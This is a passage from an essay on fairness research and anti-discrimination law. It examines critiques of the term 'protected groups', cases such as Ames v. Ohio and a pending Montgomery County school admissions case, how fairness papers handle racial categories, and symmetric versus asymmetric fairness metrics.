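It is unclear how much she wants researchers to change what they write. She introduces her discussion of the words "fairness", "accountability" and "transparency" as "a critique rather than a request to alter the language". She mentions "protected groups" about a page later, so the disclaimer may or may not apply to it. Soon afterwards she warns that people who are thoughtless with words risk never solving the actual problem. On a modest reading, she wants researchers to notice what the phrase leaves out, whatever they call the groups.

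### Carey and Wu try another word

Carey and Wu's guide to fairness research, published the next year, repeats and endorses Hampton's criticisms of "bias" and "protected groups". They too say they are offering a critique, not asking for an overhaul of a field whose terms are already confusing. But they write "marginalization attribute" where other researchers write "protected attribute", and a footnote refers the reader to their discussion of Hampton for the reason.

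That discussion contains reasons for preferring "oppressed", but Carey and Wu don't explain there why they chose "marginalized" instead. Marginalization is only one of Young's five forms of oppression, and it doesn't fit an employed woman whose boss pays her less than her male colleagues. Perhaps they wanted a word that would put off fewer readers, which is how they explain other people's preference for "bias".

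The new word changed little in the technical parts of the guide. The formulas are the same, and "sensitive attribute" still appears in places. Carey and Wu also admit that they use "algorithmic bias" liberally. They define marginalization characteristics as those "commonly referenced and reflected in non-discrimination law", which is the same list as before.

Replacing "protected" with "marginalized" makes the legal definition of disparate treatment too narrow. Carey and Wu define it as intentionally treating someone differently because of membership in a "marginalized class". This would exclude a white man whom an employer rejects because of his race, but Title VII covers him.

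Carey and Wu also put the new word into a quotation. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) describes a rule proposed by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development that would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if the algorithms did not use "protected class variables" or close proxies for them. When Carey and Wu quote this passage, they replace "protected" with "[marginalization]" both times it occurs. Readers can tell from the brackets that the text was altered, but not what the original word was.

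Anyone applying such a rule would need the original word, because it refers to a list in a statute. The Fair Housing Act covers families with children, for example, so a wealthy couple with a baby belongs to a protected class, although few people would call them marginalized. The alteration is also odd because Xiang and Raji's main complaint is that machine learning researchers borrow legal terms without their legal meanings.

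### Freeman and Crenshaw on the law itself

People suspected that a promise of protection can help keep inequality in place before machine learning existed. Freeman (1978), in *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law*, made this criticism of the US Supreme Court. Freeman wrote that, to its victims, racial discrimination is a set of conditions, such as having no job, no money and no decent housing, along with the experience of always being seen as a member of a group. Ending it means changing those conditions. From what he called the perpetrator perspective, discrimination is something that particular wrongdoers do, and ending it means making them stop. He thought American law had adopted the perpetrator perspective and was "ultimately indifferent to the condition of the victim".

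In Freeman's account, two requirements keep the law there. The fault requirement means that only deliberate discrimination counts, so someone accused of it can escape liability by showing a good reason for the decision, or no reason at all. Everyone who has not discriminated deliberately can feel innocent, and will resent sharing the burden of a remedy. The causation requirement means that victims must trace their hardship to an identifiable wrongdoer. If the people responsible died long ago, the law treats the hardship as bad luck. Freeman uses "legitimizing" to mean that once the courts have dealt with the wrongdoers they can identify, the remaining inequality looks like nobody's fault, or even deserved.

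Freeman's best example is schooling. After *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) ended legal segregation in public schools, Black children had a right to attend schools that the authorities had not deliberately segregated. But he argued that they had no right to an integrated school, or to one with as much money as white children's schools. He noted the irony that under segregation they could at least have sued for equal resources.

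*Griggs* counts against this theory because the workers won without proving intent, though only against one employer's rules. Freeman acknowledged that judges, when ordering remedies, had seemed for a while to be moving toward the victim's perspective before they drew back. Anti-discrimination law also doesn't have to work as he described. In *Fraser*, the Canadian judges considered whether a rule perpetuated women's disadvantage, which is a question about women's conditions.

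Freeman seems to have thought that the law had achieved something. Freeman's later article *Antidiscrimination Law* says that the Supreme Court's 1989 decisions set back civil rights progress more than those of any other term since the nineteenth century. There would have been little progress to lose if legal protection had only ever excused inequality.

Freeman's argument partly conflicts with Hampton's. Hampton objects that researchers' vocabulary hides the culprits, while Freeman objects that the law focuses almost entirely on culprits. They can both be right if the culprit is an institution or a whole social order. A court looking for one guilty manager will miss that kind of cause, and so will a researcher looking for an error in the data.

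Crenshaw's *Race, Reform, and Retrenchment* (1988) is closer to Hampton's subject because it discusses the effect of words. Crenshaw divided the subordination of Black Americans into symbolic and material parts. Symbolic subordination was the formal denial of equality, as with separate drinking fountains, parks and cemeteries. Material subordination meant lower pay, worse housing, poor health care and a life expectancy five to six years shorter than that of white people. Civil rights law had removed most of the symbolic part but left much of the material part. She noted that 31 percent of Black Americans were poor in 1986, compared with 11 percent of white Americans.

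Meanwhile, everyone had adopted the language of equality. Crenshaw wrote that any company could call itself an "equal opportunity employer", even if it employed no Black people. Once the "White Only" signs were gone, there was no obvious discriminator to blame, and many white Americans believed the remaining racial gaps existed because Black people lacked effort, skill or the right values. Crenshaw concluded that the rhetoric of equal opportunity had made it harder for Black people "to name their reality". Hampton makes much the same argument about the term "protected groups".

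Crenshaw supports this with opinion surveys, in which most white Americans thought that racism could no longer explain the economic gap. The surveys don't show that the rhetoric produced this belief. White people could also have formed it because they saw some Black Americans succeed, which Crenshaw also mentions, or because it was comfortable to believe.

Crenshaw did not want activists to give up the language of rights. Her article partly replies to Critical Legal Studies, a movement of left-wing legal scholars who thought appeals to rights did more harm than good. She answered that calling the reforms "merely symbolic" was "to say a great deal", since so much of the oppression had been symbolic. Rights had also brought practical help. In 1957, President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to escort Black students into a white high school. Crenshaw argued that he acted because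 the dispute over the students' legal rights had become a challenge to federal authority, and that he would never have done so simply because protesters demanded a good education for Black children. In her view, activists who spoke of needs instead of rights would have put lives at risk with no reasonable chance of success.

Little Rock counts against the idea that the language of legal protection is always meaningless. But the students there had a court order, and eventually soldiers, to enforce their protection. A researcher who labels a dataset column "protected" gives the people it describes no comparable enforcement.

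### Whether "protected" means "safe"

Hampton asks who is protected. In law, a group is protected if a prohibition on discrimination covers it. Copyright protects a novel even when people copy it illegally. Similarly, a Black applicant whom an employer rejects because of race still belongs to a protected group, and the protection consists mainly of a right to complain and to sue. Legislatures pass such laws because they expect some people to face discrimination, so if anything, the legal term implies that the group is at risk.

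On this reading, Hampton's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "protected". She is right that the groups are not safe, but lawyers who call them protected don't mean that they are. Her preferred word also couldn't replace "protected" in law, because Title VII covers both advantaged and disadvantaged groups for each trait. Xiang and Raji point out that white men brought many of the landmark cases.

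Part of her claim holds even in the legal sense of the word, because the law offers little protection in several of the areas she writes about. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people who accuse the government of racial discrimination under the Constitution must show a discriminatory purpose, not just an unequal effect. If a program keeps sending police to a Black neighborhood, residents who sue on constitutional grounds will generally lose unless they can prove that someone meant to single them out by race. Freeman criticized this requirement of fault. Hampton also mentions people abroad whom autonomous weapons might kill, and American civil rights law gives them no claim.

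The best answer to the charge of ambiguity is that machine learning researchers often write "protected" where no law applies. Xiang and Raji observe that fairness researchers study the software that selects advertisements and recommendations, although bias in it is not generally illegal. Facebook once let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity". After this became public, the lawsuits and the government's charges concerned only advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, and Facebook restricted demographic targeting only for those. A researcher who studies concert advertisements on Facebook might still call Black users a protected group, but this would be wrong in the legal sense because no prohibition covers them there.

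The tests of language models that borrow the EEOC's list move even further from the legal meaning, since most of them involve no decision about anybody. Dwork and colleagues wrote of "non-protected groups", a category that does not exist for race or sex under Title VII. In work like this, "protected" usually means "likely to be worse off", but the word suggests that somebody is looking after these people. Hampton's criticism is fair here, and pointing to the legal definition does not answer it.

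These researchers could remove the false suggestion of safety without writing "oppressed". They could write "disadvantaged" and justify it with figures on income or health, without a theory of what caused the gap. Hampton would presumably find that word too mild, for the same reasons that she rejects "bias". A researcher might also reply that "protected" is now a technical term, and that readers of these papers know it refers to a column in a table. That may be true of specialists, but the phrase also appears in guides and audit reports for non-specialists.

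Xiang and Raji see a possible benefit in research that goes beyond existing law, because it can start a discussion about what new protections to consider. The word "protected" hinders that discussion if it leads readers to think the protections already exist. A study of concert advertisements, for example, would help more if it stated that the people it studies have no legal claim.

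## The view that the label names a legal rule that covers everyone

Hampton assumes that a name for a group of people should describe something about their lives. Many lawyers would answer that "protected" only means that a rule exists, and that the same rule covers a white man and a Black woman. They would consider "oppressed" a worse legal term even where it is true, because judges would have to decide who is oppressed before deciding whether an employer had done anything wrong.

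This view is close to anti-classification, the principle that decisions should not sort people by protected characteristics, whichever group benefits. *The Trouble with Classifications* (Huq, 2024) describes how American judges apply the principle to legislation. They define a category of forbidden terms, such as racial ones, and apply strict scrutiny to any law whose text contains one. Huq writes that such rules now dominate the Supreme Court's decisions on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that binds governments. The rival principle, anti-subordination, holds that the law should break down hierarchies between groups, through unequal treatment if necessary. But a person can want discrimination law to cover everyone and still care mostly about the groups at the bottom.

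### Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, joined Ohio's Department of Youth Services as a secretary in 2004 and rose to administrator. In 2019 she applied to become a bureau chief. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the department's director and assistant director, both straight, decided that she lacked "vision" and "leadership skills", although her performance reviews had been generally positive. They then removed her from her job and offered her a lower one, which she took. A gay man got her old job, and a gay woman later became bureau chief. Ames sued under Title VII, which forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation as a form of sex discrimination.

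She lost in the lower courts because of an extra requirement. A worker without direct proof of a discriminatory motive usually starts with the steps from *McDonnell Douglas*. Five federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Ohio, also required members of a majority to show "background circumstances" suggesting that theirs was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority". They could show this with statistics that revealed a pattern, or with evidence that members of the minority group had made the decision. Ames had neither kind of evidence, and a gay woman with the same complaint would not have needed it. One of the appeals judges, Raymond Kethledge, followed the rule because precedent bound him, but wrote that it discriminated "on the very grounds that the statute forbids".

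On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. OPB's *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim ‘reverse discrimination’ in employment* (2025) quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who wrote that Title VII establishes "the same protections for every 'individual'", whether that person belongs to a minority or a majority. She relied partly on *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation* (1976), in which the Court allowed two white workers to sue an employer that had fired them over stolen cargo but kept a Black colleague it accused of the same theft. An individual right can also help members of disadvantaged groups, as it helped the Black employees in *Connecticut v. Teal*, whose claim did not depend on how the rest of their group had fared.

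Ames did not win her case, which went back to the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) points out that the decision concerns only the first stage of a lawsuit and does not make such claims more likely to succeed at trial. Judges may still consider evidence about background circumstances, but they can no longer require it.

### Judging who belongs to a group

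Justice Clarence Thomas joined Jackson's opinion and wrote a concurrence, which Justice Neil Gorsuch joined. He doubted that courts could say who belongs to a majority. The Federalist Society's *In Ames v. Ohio Youth Services, the Supreme Court Follows the Text* summarizes his examples. Men are not a majority of Americans, and white people are a majority in the country but a minority in many parts of it. A judge would have to choose which population to count, and Title VII offers no guidance because it does not mention majorities.

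These examples show that "majority" is a poor substitute for "advantaged". They do not count against "oppressed", because a group of any size can be oppressed, as Black South Africans were under apartheid despite being a large majority. But a court applying that word would need a theory of oppression, and Young, Frye and Khader disagree about what the theory should be. Courts can make such judgments, since Canadian judges do consider whether a rule worsens a group's disadvantage, but those judges split five to four over the question in *Sharma*. By comparison, an employer can read a list of traits and know in advance what the law forbids.

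Even the existing label can mislead courts. *Protected Class Gatekeeping* (Clarke, 2017) examines cases in which judges asked only whether the plaintiff was a "member of the protected class." One court dismissed the claim of a man whose harassers had used anti-Mexican slurs, because his ancestry was African American, not Mexican. Others rejected claims by white people who said white supremacist violence had harmed them, and by straight people who had suffered homophobic harassment. Some courts dismissed sex discrimination claims by gay and transgender workers because they did not consider gay or transgender people a protected class. The Supreme Court rejected that position for Title VII in 2020.

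Clarke thinks these courts misread the statutes and hinder what she takes to be the law's main aim, dismantling racism, sexism and similar biases. Hampton thinks readers learn too little from the label about the people it names, whereas Clarke thinks it leads judges to look too hard at those people when they should be looking at the bias. Substituting "oppressed class" would not have helped the man whose harassers took him for a Mexican, because he would have had to show that he belonged to the class, and perhaps also that the class was oppressed.

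A law that covers everyone does not solve this problem by itself, since Title VII already covered every race and national origin when the man lost. The court had some support in the statute's wording, which forbids discrimination because of "such individual's" national origin, and his was not Mexican. But the harassers acted on ethnic prejudice, and their mistake about his family did not make the slurs less hostile. The Americans with Disabilities Act avoids this difficulty by also covering, within limits, people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. European law went further in *CHEZ*, where a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain about a measure aimed at her Roma neighbors. After *Ames*, anyone should be able to pass the first step when the trait is race or sex, though a court might still require the plaintiff to belong to the particular group the harasser disliked.

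### Why a law for everyone might help the disadvantaged

Schoenbaum (2016), in *The Case for Symmetry in Antidiscrimination Law*, calls a law symmetrical if it protects everyone and forbids discrimination in every direction, as Title VII does for race and sex. The federal laws on age and disability are asymmetrical. The usual defense of symmetrical laws is that sorting people by race or sex is wrong whoever benefits. Schoenbaum argues that these laws also do more for subordinated groups than asymmetrical laws would.

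She first argues that if only some workers can sue or ask for special arrangements, employers may regard them as expensive and avoid hiring them. Extending the right to everyone removes this difference on paper, but removes less of it in practice if employers still expect most lawsuits to come from the same groups.

She also argues that a stereotype about one group usually has a counterpart about another. In *Knussman v. Maryland* (2001), a supervisor refused a father leave to care for his newborn and told him he could not be the main caregiver unless his wife was "in a coma or dead". An employer who believes this about fathers probably also expects mothers to put their jobs second, so the father's lawsuit challenged an assumption that holds women back at work. Ruth Bader Ginsburg used the same strategy as a lawyer in the 1970s, when she represented a widower who could not get the benefits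 that a widow with a child would have received.

Members of generally advantaged groups can also be at a disadvantage in particular places. Schoenbaum mentions a male nurse whose supervisor told him he didn't belong there, and a bank vice president who lost the position after his employer learned he was only 25. The federal age discrimination law covers only people 40 and older, so it could not have helped the banker, but he was able to sue under New Jersey's law.

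Her political argument is that people support laws that can benefit them, so a universal law should be harder to attack as favoritism. This is plausible, but the record is mixed. The Senate gave final approval to the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990 by 91 votes to 6, although the law protects only people with disabilities. Perhaps people accept one-sided laws on age and disability because they can imagine becoming old or disabled. Most people don't expect their race to change, so her argument may be stronger for race.

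Schoenbaum would make even the disability law symmetrical, so that it also protected people without disabilities. She retells a story from Senator Tom Harkin, a leading supporter of that law, about his deaf brother's job in a noisy factory. The noise didn't distract his brother, and this pleased the employer so much that he might prefer deaf workers in future. The law currently allows that preference, but if it were symmetrical, a hearing applicant could presumably sue the employer.

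Areheart (2017), in *The Symmetry Principle*, does not go this far. He agrees that symmetrical laws promote solidarity, challenge stereotypes and can respond to kinds of bias that nobody foresaw, and he would make them the default for traits such as sex, age and genetic information. But he would keep disability law one-sided, partly because giving advantaged people a "reverse" claim could further subordinate disabled people. He also defends several race-based policies. These exceptions concede a point to the other side, because legislators would have to judge which groups are disadvantaged in order to apply them. Courts would not have to make that judgment because the legislature would already have made it.

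### The objection that the rule ignores hierarchy

A legal rule that treats dominant and subordinate groups alike can block attempts to change which group is dominant. In *Fighting for Truth, Justice, and the Asymmetrical Way*, Flagg and Goldwasser argue that one-sided legal rules are sometimes necessary, and admit that this puts them at odds with a culture that depicts justice as blindfolded.

The Harvard Law Review applies the objection to *Ames*. It cites a survey in which nearly one in four LGBTQI+ adults reported workplace discrimination. If employers seldom discriminate against straight people, a court has less reason to suspect discrimination when a straight woman loses a promotion, and the "background circumstances" rule took this into account. The Review also quotes Senator Hubert Humphrey, who told the Senate in 1964 that the crux of the problem was opening jobs to Black workers.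 It concludes that *Ames*, by treating discrimination against majority and minority groups alike, continued the Court's turn toward a "colorblind" reading of equality and away from the purpose of Title VII.

The survey supports treating a straight worker's claim with more caution, but it hardly justifies a fixed requirement that can end a lawsuit before anyone has tested the employer's reasons. Such a requirement would also have defeated claims by straight workers who had suffered discrimination. By removing it, *Ames* took away little that disadvantaged workers needed.

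Critics have more reason to worry about how plaintiffs will use the principle next. In 2023 the Supreme Court relied on anti-classification in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* to strike down two universities' admissions policies meant to enroll more Black and Hispanic students. In *Ames*, Thomas wrote that some of the largest American employers had "overtly discriminated" against supposed majorities, and that employers had "long been obsessed" with diversity programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Revives Straight Woman’s Job-Bias Lawsuit*. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, agreed that Title VII protects everyone but warned before the *Ames* decision that the case could hurt people who already face barriers. The Congressional Research Service mentions lawsuits against diversity programs as a possible result.

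Defenders have two replies, which do not fit together well. The first is that a rule covering everyone still leaves room for measures against inequality. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), three years after *McDonald*, the Supreme Court let a white worker challenge a plan that reserved half the places in a factory's training program for Black workers, but it upheld the plan. Jackson dissented from the 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions and wrote the opinion in *Ames* two years later, so she evidently sees no contradiction between the two positions. Schoenbaum also argues that symmetry need not interfere with affirmative action or disparate impact claims.

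Justice Antonin Scalia warned that disparate impact doctrine might conflict with the Constitution because it can push employers to sort workers by race to avoid unequal results. Jackson cited *Griggs*, which established the doctrine, as authority for treating minority and majority workers alike. The Harvard Law Review suggests that this may make disparate impact harder to attack as a preference for minorities, but raises the concern that the doctrine would survive only by losing its original purpose.

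The other reply is that preferences are themselves discrimination, and that exceptions for good causes weaken a rule. As the Court wrote in the 2023 decision, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." People who accept this don't need to show that the rule permits affirmative action, because they see stopping it as one of the rule's purposes.

The two replies disagree about whether favoring a disadvantaged group is the same wrong as excluding it. Using "protected" only as the name of a rule does not settle this, because the word fits both Jackson's and Thomas's understandings of Title VII.

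### The Montgomery County admissions case

The Supreme Court will soon consider how far an individual right applies to a policy that never mentions race. Montgomery County, a suburb of Washington, D.C., has four selective magnet programs for middle school students. By 2013–14, Asian American students held nearly half the places. In 2016 a consulting firm told the school board that Black and Hispanic students were underrepresented, and the county began comparing applicants with others from schools with similar poverty levels. At one school, the Asian American share of offers fell from 45.6 percent over three years to 31.5 percent over the next three, according to the parents who sued. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026) argue for these parents, who are members of the Association for Education Fairness.

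During the pandemic, the county replaced its selection process with a lottery. To enter the lottery, students need good test scores, which the county again compares with those from schools with similar poverty levels. The parents say that for the science programs, students from the richest schools, where many Asian American children go, needed a math score at the 93rd percentile of the district, while students from the poorest schools needed one at the 60th.

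A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2022, and the Fourth Circuit, the regional appeals court, agreed in February 2026. The lottery's results counted against the parents, because Asian American students' share of the places was higher than their share of the applicants. This comparison is effectively a group fairness metric, because a group whose share of the places exceeds its share of the applicants has an above-average acceptance rate.

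An example shows what the parents object to. Suppose 100 students apply for 20 places, and the 30 Asian American applicants win ten of them. A school board that wants fewer Asian American students changes the criteria, and they win seven. That is 35 percent of the places, still more than their 30 percent share of the applicants. If the benchmark is a requirement, the three students who lost a place because of the change have no case, even if the board's emails prove its motive. Roper and colleagues argue that this turns an individual right into a group right, because a student has to show that enough others of the same race also did badly. Appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia have accepted arguments of this kind.

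In *Brief in Opposition*, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026) reply for the school board that the Fourth Circuit treated the benchmark as one kind of evidence, not a fixed requirement, and that all the appeals courts involved demand some proof of a discriminatory effect. They call the lottery "colorblind", attribute it to the pandemic, and note that the Asian American share rose at two of the four schools and fell at the other two. Both sides thus claim to treat students without regard to race. The judge had also found no plausible sign that the county adopted the lottery to discriminate, so the parents could still lose their lawsuit even if the Supreme Court ruled for them.

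On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). It limited the case to whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show that their racial group did badly relative to its share of the applicants. According to the docket, the parents have until December 10 to file their main brief and the school board has until January 19, 2027. Reuters expects a ruling by the end of June, in a report published by KSL, *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*.

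A ruling for the Montgomery County parents would help plaintiffs of any race who have evidence that officials meant to exclude them. Plaintiffs who can show only an unequal result, as is usual for residents of a heavily policed Black neighborhood, would still lose under *Washington v. Davis*. The same rule would apply to the parents and those residents, but it would be more useful to whichever group could find evidence of intent, such as incriminating emails.

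## The view that fairness methods wrongly treat groups as interchangeable

Since *Ames*, a straight woman and a gay woman with the same complaint must meet the same legal standard, which supporters of the ruling think fairness requires. Some critics of fairness research see the same evenhandedness in its metrics as a defect. A formula that compares two groups gives the same result whichever of them has been oppressed, so in their view it leaves out the reason for comparing them. Using Hampton's preferred word would not solve this problem, since Carey and Wu's formulas stayed the same when they wrote "marginalized" instead of "protected".

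### The hiring example with the groups swapped

The employer in the earlier example hired 40 of group A's 100 applicants and 30 of group B's. Suppose group A is white, group B is Black, and local employers refused for decades to hire Black people for such jobs. The employer fails the four-fifths rule, demographic parity and equalized odds but satisfies equal opportunity. Now suppose group A is Black and group B is white, with the same local history. All four results stay the same, even though the employer now hires more people from the group that other local employers used to refuse to hire.

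Let x be the hiring rate of the historically disadvantaged group and y the rate of the other group. A measure M is symmetric if M(x, y) = M(y, x) for any two rates. The size of the gap between the rates is symmetric, and so is the lower rate divided by the higher. The ratio that Feldman and colleagues used, x / y, is asymmetric because the disadvantaged group's rate is always the numerator. Another asymmetric measure is the shortfall, max(0, y − x), which is positive only when the disadvantaged group's rate is lower.

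| Measure | Group B disadvantaged | Group A disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lower rate divided by higher | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minority rate divided by majority rate | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Shortfall of the disadvantaged group | 0.10 | 0 |

A one-sided fairness formula is easy to write once someone has decided which group is disadvantaged. Most of the critics want more than this, because measuring a shortfall doesn't show what caused it or who put people into the groups.

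### Who assigns the racial labels

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, complain that researchers pay little attention to how people get their "protected class" labels, why the classes are protected and by whom. Their example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that gives defendants risk scores. ProPublica took the defendants' races from the records of a Florida sheriff's office. Researchers argued at length about the program's errors, but few asked how the sheriff's staff had decided who was Black. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that one of the ProPublica reporters didn't know either.

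American officials have often drawn racial lines to decide who would have rights. In 1790, Congress limited naturalization to "free white" people. In 1922, the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was Japanese, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who came from Punjab, because it did not consider him white, even though he was Caucasian. Civil rights law later used the same categories to undo some of the damage. Benthall and Haynes conclude that "Black" and "white" are ranks in a hierarchy, but that datasets record them as if they were just two kinds of people.

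They think this leaves the designer of a program with a dilemma. A program that ignores race will learn from unequal data and reproduce the inequality, while a program that uses racial labels helps to keep the ranking alive, even if its purpose is to make decisions fairer. Their way out is to look for segregation instead of race. The usual measure of housing segregation is

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

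where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighborhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If a city has two neighborhoods and 100 residents of each race, and 80 of the white residents live in one neighborhood and 80 of the Black residents in the other, D is 0.6. It would be 0 if both races were spread evenly and 1 if they lived entirely apart. Calculating D requires racial labels, so Benthall and Haynes would instead have a program search data on appearance, class and ancestry for whatever divides one neighborhood from another. Designers would then apply a fairness method to the groups it found.

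Hanna and colleagues doubt that this proposal would work. People would still interpret the new groups as races, much as customers of genetic testing companies do with their results. Groups derived from housing might also be useless for studying courts or schools. The proposal also ends by applying an ordinary fairness method, so it changes the groups but still treats them as interchangeable.

Hanna and colleagues write that fairness methods "treat groups as interchangeable, obscuring the unique oppressions encountered by each group". They want to keep racial categories but treat race as "relational" rather than as a fixed attribute of a person. Someone alone on an island would still have an attribute such as height, but could not be a tenant, because that relation requires a landlord and a set of laws. On their account, race is more like being a tenant, because it depends on how institutions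 and other people classify and treat someone.

This affects what a researcher should record. A person can have one race on a form and another in the eyes of a stranger, and Hanna and colleagues suggest using the stranger's perception to study discrimination. For example, a dataset based on official forms would list the man in Clarke's article as Black, even though his harassers used anti-Mexican slurs, and the harassment would be counted under the wrong group or missed. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of race where possible and explaining the choice. That would be hard in practice, since New York's auditors often don't have even one racial label for many applicants.

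### Racial categories in 60 fairness papers

Whether researchers treat groups as interchangeable is partly a question of fact. For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined papers from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, the conference where Hampton later published. They selected papers whose abstracts contained words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" and whose text mentioned race, then removed five short abstracts, leaving 60 papers. Abdu read these line by line and recorded how each one described race, which categories it used, and what reasons it gave.

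Twenty-four of the papers mentioned race without defining any categories. Another 12 used a placeholder that could stand for any group. These 12 fit the critics' description exactly, since replacing race with sex, or with any other division of people, would change nothing in the method. One paper in the sample went further and, having no data on protected traits, used the first two-valued column in the dataset as a substitute.

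The remaining 24 papers named specific categories, but used 14 different sets of them. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white. None used the exact categories of the US census. Only three papers explained how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other", and one left them out. Nine of the 24 gave a reason for their categories. Some reasons were technical, for example that an algorithm could handle only two groups.

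The choice of racial categories can change the result of a fairness audit. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 white applicants, 28 of 100 Black applicants and 52 of 100 Asian applicants. An audit that compares white with non-white applicants finds parity, because the hiring rate is 40 percent for both. An audit that compares Black with white applicants finds that the Black hiring rate is only 0.70 times the white rate. Abdu and colleagues warn that somebody could use this flexibility to hide discrimination. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, has since proposed a standard form on which developers would record how they chose their racial categories and what they assumed.

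The study also gives some support to Hampton's interest in words. Twenty-seven papers (45 percent) described race in terms of legal protection, the most common description. Papers that emphasized justice more often described race as a matter of social status. They rarely used the term "sensitive attribute", which was more common in papers that emphasized performance. But the researchers who care most about hierarchy may choose words that fit their interests, so the pattern doesn't show that the words influenced anyone.

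One person coded all the papers, which come from the early years of a single conference. Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has since become more self-critical. Their counts are good evidence that early fairness research was careless about race, but weaker evidence about the field today, and they don't cover companies.

### Equal error rates and unequal consequences

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that fairness research inherited three faults from American anti-discrimination law. The first is the search for a culprit, for which Freeman criticized the courts. Researchers may have stopped looking for a bigoted programmer, but they now look for bad data or a bad algorithm and still treat the surrounding society as outside their responsibility. The second is examining one trait at a time, and only the disadvantage that comes with it, which leaves the corresponding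 advantages of white people or men unexamined. The third is a preoccupation with distributing goods such as jobs and loans. Hoffmann points out that distributing these more fairly does not address insults like the search results for "black girls" that Noble described.

Her most practical objection is to metrics that compare error rates. Suppose a lender's program wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, and so satisfies equal opportunity. In the richer group, 60 of those 100 have the time and money to challenge the decision and win, but in the poorer group only 20 do. That leaves 40 people in the richer group and 80 in the poorer group without a loan they could have repaid. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critical works, also mentions the common assumption that a wrongful refusal harms everyone equally.

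Researchers could fix part of this problem while still using metrics. They could count the people who have no loan after all the appeals, or give more weight to errors that do more harm. Both changes can be written as formulas, so Hoffmann's example shows that researchers usually stop measuring too early, which is a smaller fault than the one she alleges.

It is hard to use a metric to question a system's purpose. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about education. Older standardized tests in the United States included questions that assumed knowledge of polo and regattas. Test designers learned to find and remove questions that were harder for one group than for equally able members of another, but they spent less time on how to define "ability" or on whether students wanted anyone to predict it.

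*Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) criticizes the attempt to improve fairness metrics by checking combinations of traits. When a program fails Black women, the usual solution is to add them to the list of groups and equalize the metrics again. Kong, a philosopher, argues that Black women are worse off because racism and sexism reinforce each other, and that splitting people into smaller groups doesn't address either.

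She also sees no good place to stop splitting groups into smaller ones. Thirty two-valued traits produce more than a billion combinations, so some researchers check only the larger groups. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of oppression, as when a company has driven away nearly all its Asian women. She proposes choosing groups by studying how oppression works, which at least gives a reason to include race and leave out, say, the location of an applicant's university.

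In Kong's main example, a graduate program in philosophy receives applications from 30 white men and three Black women. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, which satisfies demographic parity. Kong thinks this is unfair in a field where Black people earned about 1 percent of doctorates. In her view, the program may need to admit two or all three of the Black women. She calls equalizing statistics across groups "weak" fairness and using algorithms to reduce oppression "strong" fairness. An example of strong fairness is redesigning a tool that predicts reoffending so that it helps people stay out of prison.

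Strong fairness is harder to check. Two auditors with the same data will calculate the same hiring ratio, but they could easily disagree about whether a program reduces oppression. *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Kong, Hoffmann and Hampton, offers ten recommendations instead of a formula. Designers following them would examine their assumptions about neutrality and sometimes decide not to deploy a system. Such advice may improve a design, but a regulator could hardly use it to tell which employers have complied.

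### Anti-subordination

The legal version of this view is anti-subordination, the rival of anti-classification. Its best-known early statement is a 1976 article by the law professor Owen Fiss, "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause". Fiss thought judges should ask whether a law worsened or prolonged the low position of a "specially disadvantaged group", rather than whether it sorted people by race. Such a group had to be a real social group, whose members' welfare and sense of identity were tied to its standing. It also had to have been at the bottom for a long time and have little political power. Fiss considered Black Americans the clearest case.

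The last condition resembles Justice Stone's footnote about minorities that cannot defend themselves through politics. But Fiss, unlike Stone, concluded that a preference for Black applicants does not violate his principle, because white people are not a specially disadvantaged group. Swapping the two groups would therefore reverse his verdict, although it would leave a symmetric metric unchanged.

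Xiang and Raji observe that fairness researchers know anti-classification well, since they try to follow it when they delete the race column from a dataset, but rarely name anti-subordination as a goal. They ask whether researchers would want their definitions of fairness to be used by members of a majority against a minority. Group metrics fit neither principle very well. A program that adjusts its decisions to equalize two hiring rates takes race into account, which anti-classification forbids. It makes the same adjustment when white applicants have the lower rate, so it serves anti-subordination only when the group with the lower rate is also disadvantaged in society.

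### Facebook's rule on "white men" and "black children"

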